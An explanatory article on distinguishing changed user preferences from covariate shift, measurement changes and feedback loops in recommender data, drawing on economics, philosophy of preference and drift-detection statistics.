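# Detecting when users' preferences have changed rather than the input distribution

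## What a deployed system records, and seven explanations for a change in it

Preference change detection is the problem of deciding, from a deployed system's data, whether its users now want different things or something else altered the data. It arises for any system that learns from people's behaviour. Recommender systems, which choose the articles, songs or products to show each user, learn from clicks, listens and purchases. Chat assistants learn from users' ratings of their answers. Developers treat these responses as evidence of what people want, and often retrain the system when the responses change. But a click rate can also fall for reasons unrelated to what users want.

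### The record

A typical record has five parts: a user, an input, the options shown, a response and a time. The input, written X, is what the system observes about an occasion before the user responds, such as the device or the request. The response, written Y, is the user's action, such as a click, a purchase or a thumbs-up.

*EB-NeRD* (Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues, 2024) is a published record of this kind from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet, covering six weeks of 2023 and more than a million readers. Each entry contains an anonymous user number, the time, the device type, the articles in view, the articles clicked, the reading time and how far the reader scrolled. It does not record why a reader clicked. The published version also shuffles the order of the articles in view, so an analyst cannot tell whether an article lost clicks because it moved down the page. The researchers fixed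 each reader's subscription status when they assembled the data, so the record does not show who subscribed or cancelled during the period.

Other logs have larger gaps. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) audited a mobile news app from January to June 2026 and compared 11,440 clicks with the list of articles that the app had recommended to the same reader on the same day. Only 11.29% of the clicks were on an article in that list, against about 9% expected by chance. Most clicks came from elsewhere in the app, chiefly from headline modules, so the recommendation log usually does not contain the options from which the reader was choosing. A click also records only that an article opened, not whether the reader read it. The app asked readers to state their interests but stored only the current version of each profile, so the profiles cannot show when a reader's stated interests changed.

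### Distributions and a worked example

A distribution lists the values something can take and the share of occasions on which each occurs. If half of all showings of long articles happen on desktop computers and half on phones, those two shares make up the distribution of the input, P(X). A conditional distribution does the same for only those occasions that have something in common. For example, 60% of desktop showings might end in a click and 40% might not. P(Y|X), read as "the distribution of Y given X", contains one such distribution for each input.

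Multiplying the two gives the joint distribution, the share of occasions that falls on each combination of input and response:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

With the figures above, 30% of showings (0.5 × 0.6) are on a desktop and end in a click. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives both this formula and the equivalent P(Y) × P(X|Y), which starts from the response. Starting from the input suits a system that observes the device before the click.

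An imaginary news app's click rate on long articles falls from 40% in January to 30% in June. In January, half the showings are on desktop, where readers click 60% of the time, and half are on phones, where they click 20% of the time. The fall to 30% can happen in at least three ways.

| | Desktop share of showings | Desktop click rate | Phone click rate | Overall click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
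| January | 50% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| June, only the mix changes | 25% | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| June, only the rates change | 50% | 45% | 15% | 30% |
| June, both change | 40% | 48% | 18% | 30% |

When only the mix changes, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not, which statisticians call covariate shift. For example, desktop and phone readers are each as likely to click as before, but more of the showings now happen on phones. A change in the rates alone is a change in P(Y|X), or concept drift in the narrow sense. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) uses the term for any change in the distribution that generates the data, and separates "virtual" drift in P(X) from "real" drift in P(Y|X). The narrower sense is more useful here because a change in preferences would normally appear in P(Y|X).

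When both the mix and the rates change, there is more than one way to divide the ten-point fall between them. Applying January's rates to June's mix gives an overall click rate of 36%, which attributes four points to the mix and six to the rates. Applying June's rates to January's mix gives 33%, which attributes seven points to the rates and three to the mix. Both calculations are correct, so an analyst has to say which comparison they mean.

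Concept drift can also appear when no reader's preferences have changed. Suppose that subscribers click on 75% of the long articles they see at a desktop and 25% of those they see on a phone, while other readers click on 15% and 5%. Subscribers account for three quarters of the showings on each device in January and half in June. The desktop rate then falls from 60% to 45% and the phone rate from 20% to 15%, as in the version where only the rates change, although no reader has changed. If the app records only the device, subscription status is hidden context, meaning that it affects the response but is missing from the recorded input. If the app had recorded it, the same events would have counted as covariate shift.

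### Seven explanations

Clicks on long articles might fall between January and June for any of these reasons:

1. Different inputs: readers open the app more often on phones, where they click on fewer long articles.
2. Different people: a promotion brings in newcomers who never cared for long articles, or the readers who loved them leave.
3. Different options shown: the long articles on offer in June are duller, or sit beside short videos that compete for the same tap.
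4. A changed meaning of the response: the app begins to count a click only once the page has fully loaded, so the same behaviour produces fewer recorded clicks.
5. False feedback: bots inflated the clicks on long articles in January and had gone by June.
6. Preferences changed by outside causes: readers took up podcasts in the spring and now prefer to get their long stories that way.
7. Preferences changed by the system: months of short articles at the top of the feed gave readers a taste for them that they would not otherwise have acquired.

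Only two of the seven explanations, outside causes and the system's influence on tastes, involve a change of preference, meaning that the same person would now rank the same options differently. The other five can produce the same decline on a chart. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, list measurement error and unrecorded factors alongside user behaviour as causes of a change in P(Y|X). *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (2025) describes drift in recommenders as an intricate combination of user behaviour, changes to the system such as a new interface, and outside events.

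YouTube's view counts in 2025 show how easily a counting fault can be mistaken for lost interest. From about 10 August, many technology channels lost a large part of their recorded desktop views, while views on phones, tablets and televisions held steady. Some creators blamed the start of the school year or declining channels. *Digging deeper into YouTube's view count discrepancy* (Geerling, 2025) gives reasons to doubt both explanations. The video maker Jeff Geerling's views had fallen by 40–50% in a month, but his likes, comments and advertising revenue had not. He suspected ad blockers, which are common among technical audiences on desktop computers. According to the ad-blocking company AdGuard, cited in TechRadar's *Google says adblockers caused YouTube views count to drop*, volunteers had added a rule to a widely used filter list on 11 August that blocked a background request thought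 to be tied to view counting. The videos still played. The volunteers disabled the rule on 10 September, a similar rule was added to a second list and removed within the following week, and by 19 September Geerling's desktop views were back near their old level. YouTube denied any systemic issue but acknowledged that ad blockers could affect reported counts. The evidence is circumstantial, but a loss of interest would not easily explain why only desktop views fell, or why they fell and recovered around the same times as the filter rules were added and removed.

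Platforms also change the meaning of a response on purpose. Since 24 August 2026, YouTube has counted a view from a video's first frame (YouTube, 2026). Previously, the viewer had to click or watch past the initial seconds. The company kept the old count as "engaged view", so analysts can compare the months before and after the change. YouTube had already dropped the minimum watch time for Shorts, its short videos, in March 2025.

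False feedback is a more familiar problem, and platforms routinely filter it out. Google removes irregular playbacks such as spam from YouTube's public view counts. Kruse and colleagues excluded anyone with more than 1,000 clicks in three weeks to remove abnormal activity. Such a threshold may exclude a few devoted readers as well as bots. If a filter became stricter between January and June, the recorded click rate would fall even if nothing else changed.

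Several explanations can hold at once. A redesign of the phone app might attract new readers, put different articles in front of them and log taps in a new way, in the same week. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, which addresses the same problem in medical data, conjectures that the sources of such shifts occur together more often than not. It also warns against taking an unchanged distribution as proof that nothing happened. In the news app, for example, if the click rates fell to 45% on desktop and 15% on phones while the desktop share rose from a half to five sixths, the overall rate would stay at 40%.

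The system can also be the underlying cause in explanations other than the last on the list. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts the effects of automated decisions by the part of the process they alter. Recommended news can shift a reader's opinions, which is an effect on the person. A speech assistant that understands non-native speakers poorly may drive them away, which changes who is left in the data. The time a user spends looking at something depends on what the system showed, even if the user's interests stay the same. Evidence that a system caused a change in its records therefore does not establish that it changed anyone's preferences.

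### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

The diagnosis matters because each explanation calls for a different repair.

| Explanation | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Different inputs | Reweight old records to match the new mix, or collect new ones where the old are too few |
| Different people | Reweight to match the new population, or start recording the trait that sets the newcomers apart |
| Different options shown | Log the options and compare responses to similar ones |
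| A changed meaning of the response | Repair the measurement, or run the old measure beside the new |
| False feedback | Filter out the accounts responsible |
| Preferences changed by outside causes | Retrain on recent responses |
| Preferences changed by the system | Stop or reduce the influence before retraining |

Reweighting means counting some records more than others. If only the mix has changed, the app's developers can count each January desktop record as half a record and each phone record as one and a half, and the January data then give the correct June figure of 30%. If only the rates have changed, every weight equals one and the estimate stays at 40%, so the developers need June's responses.

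Cai and colleagues tried such remedies on a model that predicts from US census data whether a person has a job. In one test the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under, and reweighting raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. In another the data contained nobody over 25, so there were no older people to reweight, but new data covering all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. A third model, trained in West Virginia without information on education, was 61% accurate in Maryland. Adding education to the West Virginia data raised that to 70% without retraining on data from Maryland. Unlike the engineers of a news app, the researchers knew the right diagnosis in advance because they had created the shifts themselves.

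Retraining is the usual response to falling accuracy, but it can do harm when the diagnosis is wrong. After a counting fault like YouTube's, a model retrained on the recorded views would predict less interest from desktop viewers and might recommend the affected channels less. Geerling raised this concern but had no evidence that it had happened.

The harm can compound when the system itself caused the change. Part of the problem arises even if nobody's tastes change. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) illustrates this with two film viewers, one who likes drama and horror and another who likes drama and science fiction. By chance, the recommender shows both of them a drama, and both rate it highly. It retrains on those ratings, recommends more drama, gets more high ratings, and ends up treating the two viewers as identical.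 Their ratings of a single science-fiction film would have revealed the difference, but the system has stopped offering any. Naive retraining biases the estimate of preferences because it treats each round of data as independent, even though earlier responses determined what the system showed later. Testing the retrained model may not expose the error. Only recommended items receive feedback, so adding that feedback to the test data carries the bias into the evaluation (*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, 2025).

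Simulations suggest that the effect builds up over time. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) started from real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening histories, then simulated users who accepted recommendations with a fixed probability while the recommender retrained periodically. Each user's consumption became less varied over time with every recommender tested. Yet in a comparison of users at the end of the runs, those who accepted recommendations more often could appear to have more varied consumption. Some of the narrowing may come from the simulation's assumption that users also choose partly from their own past favourites and partly from whatever is popular.

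If tastes do change, the feedback loop can also reinforce itself by changing them. Suppose the news app favours short articles and its readers gradually come to prefer them. Clicks on long articles drop to 30%, the developers retrain the model, and the new model shows even fewer long articles. Its predictions may be excellent at every step, because readers now do want what it predicts. Random recommendations would break the loop but make the app worse, so Krauth and colleagues reweight the responses to correct for how the system chose what to show. They assume that each user's true preferences stay fixed. Their correction can fix a wrong estimate of what readers like, but if the app has changed what readers like, the developers have to change what it shows them.

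## What a preference is and when one has changed

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person ranks one thing above another. A news app's reader can therefore like long articles as much as ever and still stop preferring them to podcasts, if she has come to like podcasts more. Philosophers and economists disagree about what makes it true that a person has such a ranking.

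### Three notions of preference

On one view, a preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another. A user prefers videos to articles if she would open the video when she could have either. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences this way, without reference to states of mind, and some economists still use the term in this sense.

On another view, a preference is a latent utility, a number that an analyst assigns to each option, with higher numbers for the options a person tends to choose. The analyst can't observe these numbers directly and so estimates them from choices, usually allowing for mistakes and for influences such as an item's place on the page. Some philosophers hold that a preference of this kind is real if the best theory of the person's behaviour needs it.

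A preference can also be a considered judgement about what one wants. The philosopher Richard Arneson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines it as what someone would prefer after thorough deliberation, with full information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. This is hard to find out, and the usual substitute is to ask people, who may answer carelessly or may not know.

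A reader's disposition to choose, latent utility and considered judgement can differ. Suppose that when an app places a short video above a long article, she opens the video 80% of the time and the article 20%. When the article is on top, she opens the video 40% of the time and the article 60%. Asked when she has time to reflect, she says she would rather spend her time on long articles. Her disposition to choose depends on the layout. A utility model that assumes the top place helps both items equally assigns the video a higher utility, because she opens it 60% of the time when the two layouts are equally common. Her considered judgement favours the article. If the app moves its articles to the top in June, she will open them more often, while her latent utility and her judgement stay the same.

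Disagreement of this kind is common outside news apps. Loewenstein (1996) observed in *Out of Control* that people often knowingly act against their own interest, and included drug relapse among his examples. If a smoker wants to quit but keeps buying cigarettes, his purchases and his judgement imply different preferences. A system that learns only from purchases will not detect a change on the day he decides to quit.

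### Separating a changed preference from everything else

A new ranking of the same options counts as a change of preference only if the person's beliefs and circumstances have stayed the same. With that condition, the definition works for any of the three notions, provided the analyst uses the same notion before and after. It is harder to decide what counts as the same option and the same circumstances.

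A diner may stop ordering a dish after learning that it is unhealthy, even though the value he places on each outcome stays the same. Suppose he values the dish at 10 if it is harmless and 2 if it is not, and values the alternative at 6. When he puts the chance of harm at 10%, the dish is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 to him, so he orders it. When he puts the chance at 90%, the dish is worth 2.8, so he orders the alternative. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey models preference change this way, with beliefs changing while the value of each fully described outcome stays fixed.

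*Preference Change*, a 2023 book on decision theory by Strohmaier and Messerli, separates derived preferences, which rest on other preferences and beliefs, from fundamental ones, which do not. The diner's ranking of the two dishes is derived. If he went back to the dish after learning that the health warning was a mistake, no fundamental preference had changed. But if he stayed away because he had come to find the dish disgusting, his taste had changed too, even though the warning started the change. Strohmaier and Messerli also describe someone who loses all interest in social events after a letter brings news of a death. The letter gives no reason to think parties are worse than before, so a fundamental preference has changed, not just a belief.

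The options on offer can convey information. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a guest stays for tea when the alternative is going home, but on the next visit leaves at once when the host offers tea or cocaine. The guest has reversed a choice between tea and home because the new option revealed something about the host. Similarly, a news recommender that adds a lurid story to its front page may lose clicks on serious stories if readers conclude that the whole paper has lowered its standards.

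A person may also discover a preference they already had. A woman who first hears jazz at forty and loves it may have done this, or she may have acquired a new preference. Philosophers who study incomplete rankings make a similar distinction. Some gaps in a ranking can close in only one way, because an answer already exists and the person lacks only the knowledge or reflection to find it. Others could close in several ways, so the first hearing creates a ranking that did not exist before. A liking that appears at the first hearing fits discovery better than one that grows over fifty hearings, but even slow growth is ambiguous because she may be getting better at listening.

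A listener tired of a song is a different case, because the feeling may pass. Redden (2015), in *Desire over Time*, treats satiation as a decrease in liking and discusses how people recover from it. If the listener ranks the song as highly as she used to after a month without it, she was satiated. If a long rest makes no difference, her preference has changed. Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation*, instead model satiation and habituation levels as state variables that change a person's preferences from one moment to the next. Either usage can describe the same listener, but theirs counts even temporary satiation as a change in preference. The distinction between satiation and a lasting change is useful to a music service because a satiated listener needs a break from the song, while a listener whose taste has changed needs other songs.

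Moods and appetites shift even more quickly, and they can distort what people say they will want later. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen had participants choose between healthy and unhealthy snacks for a later occasion, and their hunger when choosing affected what they picked. Users' answers to a survey about what they want next month can therefore reflect how they feel today, and two surveys at different hours could show a change in someone whose preferences are stable.

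The new parent is the hardest case. Before the birth she preferred a concert to an evening at home, and now she stays home. Lack of sleep and the price of a babysitter are circumstances, so if she would go to the concert after a full night's rest and with free childcare, her preference has not changed. If she would still stay in, we could say either that her preference changed or that the option did, since an evening at home now includes the child. The definition doesn't settle which, because she never faces the same pair of options before and after the birth. Her choice between two films of equal length would be better evidence. If she can no longer bear thrillers in which children come to harm, the change is easier to attribute to her preference, because the films and the time and money needed to watch them are the same as before.

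Someone who quits smoking after a tax rise but would start again at the old price has responded to the price. But the price is rarely the only thing that changed. Rees-Jones and Rozema, in *Price Isn't Everything*, found that state cigarette tax rises coincide with more anti-smoking funding, more media coverage of smoking, more lobbying and more restrictions on where people can smoke. He may have quit because of the price, a news report or a ban at his workplace. If he no longer wants cigarettes after a year without them, even at the old price, the tax led to a change of taste.

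### Stigler and Becker's case for stable tastes

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) gave a five-step argument that economists should explain all such cases without assuming that tastes changed.

1. What people ultimately want are "commodities", such as the appreciation of music or social distinction, which they produce for themselves from purchased goods, time and skill.
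2. Tastes for these commodities are stable over time and much the same from person to person.
3. Every commodity has a shadow price, the cost to that person of producing one more unit. It depends on market prices, on the value of the person's time and on skill.
4. Experience alters skill. Past listening, for example, leaves a stock of "consumption capital" that makes later listening more rewarding.
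5. People consume more of a commodity when its shadow price falls.

Behaviour can therefore change a great deal while tastes stay fixed. Suppose a novice's time is worth £10 an hour and an hour of listening gives her one unit of appreciation, so each unit costs £10. After a year of practice, an hour yields two units and the cost of each falls to £5. She now consumes more appreciation, but she spends more time on music only if she responds strongly enough to the lower cost. If she goes from 10 units to 30, her listening rises from 10 hours to 15, but if she goes from 10 units to 15, it falls to seven and a half. A streaming log records only the hours, so the same drop in cost could appear as either a rise or a fall in listening.

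Heroin works the other way, because past use reduces the user's capacity for euphoria and each unit of euphoria then takes more of the drug. The user ends up with less euphoria, and uses more heroin if the demand for euphoria barely falls as its shadow price rises. Stigler and Becker treat advertising as knowledge, "real or fancied", that makes a product seem to yield more of what the buyer wanted all along. If advertising doubles the amount of a commodity that people believe they get from a product, it halves the commodity's shadow price. On their account, people follow fashion out of a constant desire for social distinction, and they need new clothes because the old ones no longer set them apart.

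Stigler and Becker conceded that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof" and asked economists to judge it by its usefulness. They argued that changes of taste can explain anything, whereas explanations based on prices and incomes must follow rules, such as that people buy less of a good when its price rises. Their account also predicts that a tax will reduce the use of a good greatly if experience makes it more rewarding, as with music, but only a little if experience makes it less rewarding, as with heroin.

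The usual objection is that stable tastes can't be refuted if circumstances are described richly enough. If a reader abandons long articles for videos, an economist can suppose that the reader's stock of article-reading skill has run down, and if the reader returns to articles, that it has recovered. Nobody measures the stock separately, so no pattern of clicks could count against this explanation. Stigler and Becker wanted to stop economists from explaining any behavior by assuming a change in tastes, but their theory lets economists assume a change in circumstances instead. The theory makes testable predictions only after someone has specified what builds up the stock and how it affects choices.

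Strohmaier and Messerli add that the hidden commodities and stocks can be as arbitrary as the taste changes they replace. They also point out that heroin acts on the nervous system, where preferences presumably reside, so it would be odd if it did not change tastes. Bradley (2008) compares three models in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*. In the first, preferences change only because of new information. In the second, prior beliefs can also change, and in the third, so can fundamental desires. Only the third allows for a diner who is no better informed and simply likes different food.

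For a recommender, the disagreement is partly about words. If months of recommended jazz turn a pop listener into a jazz enthusiast, Stigler and Becker would say the service built her skill as a listener, while others would say it changed her taste. Either way, she would now choose jazz over pop, and she might not have without the recommendations. But the service can claim to have left her preferences alone only under Stigler and Becker's description.

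### Testing whether one set of tastes can explain the choices

Analysts can test whether tastes are stable once they have fixed how to describe each choice, by listing the goods, their prices and the budget. Economists who study revealed preference then check whether any single ranking could have produced all the purchases.

If a person buys quantities q at prices p in a given period, they spend p·q. A bundle q₁ is directly revealed preferred to q₂ if p₁·q₁ ≥ p₁·q₂, meaning that the person bought q₁ when q₂ cost no more. The consistency condition, the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), applies to chains of such comparisons. If a chain leads from q₁ to q₂, then at the prices of period 2 the person must not have paid more for q₂ than q₁ would have cost. Otherwise they passed up a cheaper bundle that they liked at least as much.

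Suppose a reader buys articles and videos with credits:

| | Price of an article | Price of a video | Articles bought | Videos bought | Cost of these purchases | Cost of the other month's purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| June | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 8 |

In both January and June, she paid 10 credits for her bundle when the other month's bundle would have cost 8. No stable ranking fits both choices, as long as she always has some use for extra credits. She moved towards videos as they became more expensive, so prices cannot explain the move.

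The test works only when the budgets cross, meaning that each allows some purchases that the other does not. Suppose instead that June's prices match January's but the reader has 20 credits and buys 2 articles and 16 videos. She could have afforded January's bundle in June, but not June's bundle in January, so the two choices cannot conflict. She may like articles much less than she did, or she may buy more of them when she has fewer credits. If prices and budget both stay the same, even a complete reversal in what she buys passes the test, because the bundles cost the same and she may be indifferent between them. Passing is therefore weak evidence that tastes are stable.

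In *Prices versus preferences*, Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015) turned the test into a measure of how far tastes must have moved. They start from a fixed utility v(q) and add a term αq₁, where q₁ is now the quantity of one good and α can differ between periods. A fall in α affects purchases in the same way as a rise in the good's price, because the person behaves as if facing a "virtual price" of p₁ − α/λ, where λ is the utility of one more unit of money. In the credits example, with January's tastes as the starting point, the contradiction disappears only if an article's virtual price in June is above 2. The actual price was 1, so the reader's willingness to pay for an article must have fallen by more than one credit.

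Adams and colleagues proved that if the quantity of one good differs in every period, changes in the taste for that good alone can explain any prices and purchases. The virtual price has no upper limit, so an analyst can always set it high enough to outweigh every conflicting comparison. The claim that tastes changed is then as hard to refute as Stigler and Becker's claim that tastes are stable. Adams and colleagues therefore look for the smallest change in taste that fits the data, and assume that only one taste changed.

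Adams and colleagues applied the method to tobacco in the United Kingdom between 1980 and 2000, when its price rose relative to other goods and people smoked less. The data came from a spending survey of about 7,000 randomly selected households a year. They used every second year, partly to give smoking habits time to weaken. They followed people who were 25 to 35 in 1980, an age by which nearly all smokers have started, and split them by whether they had stayed in school past the minimum leaving age. Within each group they compared light, moderate and heavy smokers. Because incomes had grown, the actual budgets might not have crossed, so they estimated what each group would have bought with just enough money, at the new prices, to repeat its previous purchases.

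The higher price alone could not explain the fall in smoking in any group. Tastes moved further away from tobacco among the more educated, and the gap between the education groups was statistically significant for light and moderate smokers but not for heavy ones. Among less educated heavy smokers, the estimated change was indistinguishable from zero in several periods. When the researchers also took drinking into account, the gap stayed significant only for moderate smokers who drank little.

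The result is good evidence against price as the only explanation, but much weaker evidence that preferences changed in the strict sense. Between 1984 and 1996, the share of people who believed that smoking causes heart disease rose from 45% to 83% among the more educated and from 40% to 72% among the less educated. The method counts the effect of such beliefs as a change of taste, although many of these smokers may have been in the diner's position. The survey also sampled different households each time, so Adams and colleagues had to assume that price and taste changes never altered how people within an education group ranked by how much they smoked, which they call a strong assumption.

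### What a digital service would need

A digital service could avoid some of these problems, since it can follow the same account for years. It would need to know that only one person uses the account, how much of each item that person chose, the price of each item and the total budget. Choices made elsewhere matter too, because a reader who buys fewer articles in the app may have subscribed to a newspaper. The recommendation log that Park audited would not meet these requirements, since most clicks were on articles outside the log.

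Relative prices must also vary enough for the budgets to cross. The service could vary them at random, so that price changes did not coincide with marketing campaigns the way tobacco taxes coincide with health campaigns. It would also help to give users several budgets within the same week. People make careless choices, and the number of contradictions in a single week, when tastes have had little time to change, gives a benchmark for the number between January and June. To rule out the diner and the tired listener, the service would need records of what users had recently consumed and surveys of what they believed about the items.

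Many services charge a flat fee or nothing, so playing one more song costs no money. An analyst could instead use time in place of money as the budget, and advertisements or waiting times in place of prices. The analyst would then have to assume that the data covered all of users' free time and that users minded waiting as much in June as in January. The second assumption may not hold for a student with exams in June.

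## Covariate shift, concept drift and the limits of testing

Most services record only inputs and responses, not users' budgets or beliefs. An analyst can use this data to investigate whether P(X) or P(Y|X) changed, but neither answer is enough to establish whether preferences changed. A change in P(Y|X) is also much harder to test for than a change in P(X).

### Real and virtual drift

Virtual drift, a change in P(X), and real drift, a change in P(Y|X), can happen together. Covariate shift is virtual drift alone.

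Authors disagree about which of these changes count as "concept drift". *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to any change in the joint distribution P(X, Y). *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) reserves it for a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays the same, and points out that many methods presented as concept drift detectors monitor only P(X). *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines real drift as a change in P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs that go with each response. In the news app, when only the mix of devices changes, desktop's share of all clicks falls from 75% to 50%, which is real drift by this definition but covariate shift by the usual one. *Learning from Data Streams* also excludes foreseeable changes such as the seasons, while Hinder and colleagues count the return of an old distribution as "reoccurring drift".

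Here the term keeps its narrow sense of real drift, foreseeable or not, whether or not P(X) changes too.

*STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) calls users' changing interest in a service an archetype of concept drift. But concept drift can occur without a change in preferences. For example, after YouTube changed how it counts views in August 2026, the same viewing would have produced more recorded views.

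Preferences can also change without concept drift. Suppose a music service records a listener's search as the input, X, and records whether he plays the top result as the response, Y. After coming to prefer jazz to pop, he searches mostly for jazz but still plays the top result 80% of the time for either genre. The change appears only in P(X), so a test for changes in P(Y|X) would not detect it.

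### Detectors that use only inputs

Responses often arrive late or not at all. A lender may wait one to three years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and a chat assistant's users may rate few of its answers. Engineers have therefore built label-free detectors, which look for trouble using only the inputs and the model's own predictions. ("Label" is the machine-learning term for the recorded response.)

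A detector that uses only inputs and predictions cannot find a change confined to P(Y|X). For example, two versions of June in the news app could both have half the showings on desktop but differ in click rates. In one, readers click 60% of the time on desktop and 20% on phones, as in January. In the other, the rates are 45% and 15%. The inputs are the same in both, and a fixed model makes the same predictions from them, so any statistic computed from inputs and predictions has the same distribution, and the detector is equally likely to raise an alarm in either version.

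*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tested four monitors on 1.37 million loans made between 2008 and 2018. The monitors compared each year's applications, and a model's predictions about them, with those of 2008. Reversing the recorded outcome of up to 25% of the loans did not change any monitor's reading. This was certain in advance because the monitors don't use outcomes, and the study presents it as a check on its software. Even with the outcomes unaltered, all four monitors were above their alarm thresholds in every year from 2012, because borrowers and lending standards had changed. The lender could not have learned from an alarm, or from the absence of one, whether similar borrowers had become more likely to default.

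The contrast is just as sharp in image recognition. In *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, Sanderink (2026) pooled a model's estimates of its own error over 10,000 images and measured how well the pooled estimate separated changed from unchanged data, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The estimate scored 0.955 when the images were corrupted and exactly 0.500 when only their labels had changed.

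### What label-free detectors assume

Label-free methods do not use responses, so they can support conclusions about them only with an assumption that links P(Y|X) to the inputs. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, when nothing is known about a model, its accuracy on new data can be determined only if the assumptions, the old data and the new inputs together allow only one P(Y|X).

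Different assumptions about what stayed fixed can give very different estimates of the click rate. Suppose the news app's desktop share falls from 50% to 40% and June's clicks are missing. Under covariate shift, January's click rates of 60% on desktop and 20% elsewhere still apply, so the overall rate is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 36%. Label shift, another common assumption, instead holds P(X|Y) fixed, so desktop still accounts for three quarters of clicks and one third of showings without a click. The only click rate that then produces a 40% desktop share is 16%, since 0.16 × ¾ + 0.84 × ⅓ = 0.40. Both estimates fit all the available data, and Garg and colleagues show that no single method can be right in both cases.

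Assuming label shift makes sense when the response causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) uses this assumption to estimate a new mix of labels by a similar calculation, with a model's predictions in place of the device. The assumption is harder to defend for clicks, because a click does not determine which device the reader was using. The inputs can sometimes rule out an assumption, as a desktop share below one third would rule out label shift.

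According to Pham and colleagues, unsupervised detectors generally assume that concept drift comes with a change in the inputs, and they miss it when the inputs stay the same. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) builds the same assumption into its goal, which is to raise an alarm if the inputs have changed and the model performs worse on them.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to models for tabular data. Its monitor briefly retrains part of a model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch while staying correct on old labelled examples. If the model can do both easily, the new inputs are probably unfamiliar. In six of the seven datasets where accuracy had dropped substantially, the better of two versions of the monitor flagged at least 99% of batches. But both versions also flagged at least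 98% of batches in a bank marketing dataset where accuracy had dropped by only 4.4 percentage points. The researchers put concept drift outside the method's scope.

### Why a model's errors are a poor substitute

Once responses arrive, people usually monitor the model's error rate. Hinder and colleagues warn that the error rate is only loosely connected to real drift, and that the connection depends on the model. Suppose the news app's model predicts a click on every desktop showing and none on phones. In January it is right 70% of the time (0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 80%). If the desktop share then falls to 25% and the click rates stay the same, accuracy rises to 75% without any concept drift. If instead both click rates fall by ten points, to 50% and 10%, accuracy stays at 70% despite the large change in P(Y|X), because the model gains on phones exactly what it loses on desktop.

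### A theorem on comparing responses

Comparing P(Y|X) in the two months directly would be better, but ordinary two-sample tests can't do this, as *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes. These tests can compare the joint distributions of X and Y, but those also differ when only the mix of inputs has changed.

Lee, Cha and Kim (2026), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, proved that the difficulty is fundamental. Their null hypothesis is that P(Y|X) is the same in both samples at essentially every input. A test examines the samples and either raises an alarm or does not. Its power against a particular change is the probability that it raises the alarm when that change has happened. The theorem concerns continuous data, such as the exact time at which a reader opens an article and the time spent reading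 it:

If a test raises a false alarm with probability at most α whenever there is no concept drift, then it detects any given concept drift with probability at most α.

With α at 5%, such a test has at most a 5% chance of detecting a real change, however many records it uses. Comparing P(X) alone is much easier, because permutation tests, which shuffle the records between the two months, can limit false alarms without such assumptions and still detect many changes.

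The source of the trouble is that no continuous input ever recurs exactly. An argument in three steps shows why that matters:

1. Suppose that readers spend about four minutes on a long article in January and one minute in June, whatever the time of day. This is concept drift.
2. Now imagine a world in which reading time depends on a distant decimal digit of the opening time. In both months, readers spend about four minutes if the digit is even and one minute if it is odd. Nearly all of January's openings happen to fall on even digits and nearly all of June's on odd ones. P(Y|X) is the same in both months, so there is no concept drift.
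3. For any given test, the digit can be so far out that the test raises the alarm almost equally often in the two worlds. It may do so at most 5% of the time in the world without concept drift, so it can do hardly better in the world with it. Moving the digit further out and making the exceptions rarer removes the remaining difference.

A test without assumptions has to allow for the second world, even though nobody believes that readers behave that way. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) describes the trick as hiding a dependence in digits finer than any measurement. The trick works equally well for clicks, since such a digit could determine whether a reader clicks.

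### Assumptions that rescue testing

The problem is easiest to avoid with discrete inputs, because their values recur. If the app records only whether the device is a desktop or a phone, an analyst can use ordinary tests to compare January's and June's click rates on each type of device. Sutherland proves that, with discrete inputs, a test can limit false alarms at every sample size and still detect any fixed dependence given enough data.

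When inputs are continuous, the analyst can assume that similar inputs lead to similar responses, which is called smoothness. If readers at 08:14 behave almost like readers at 08:15, how long they read cannot depend on a distant decimal digit of the time of day. The analyst can then divide the day into bins and treat records in the same bin as having the same input. A local permutation test shuffles the month labels within each bin many times and counts how often the shuffled data show a difference between months at least as large as the real one.

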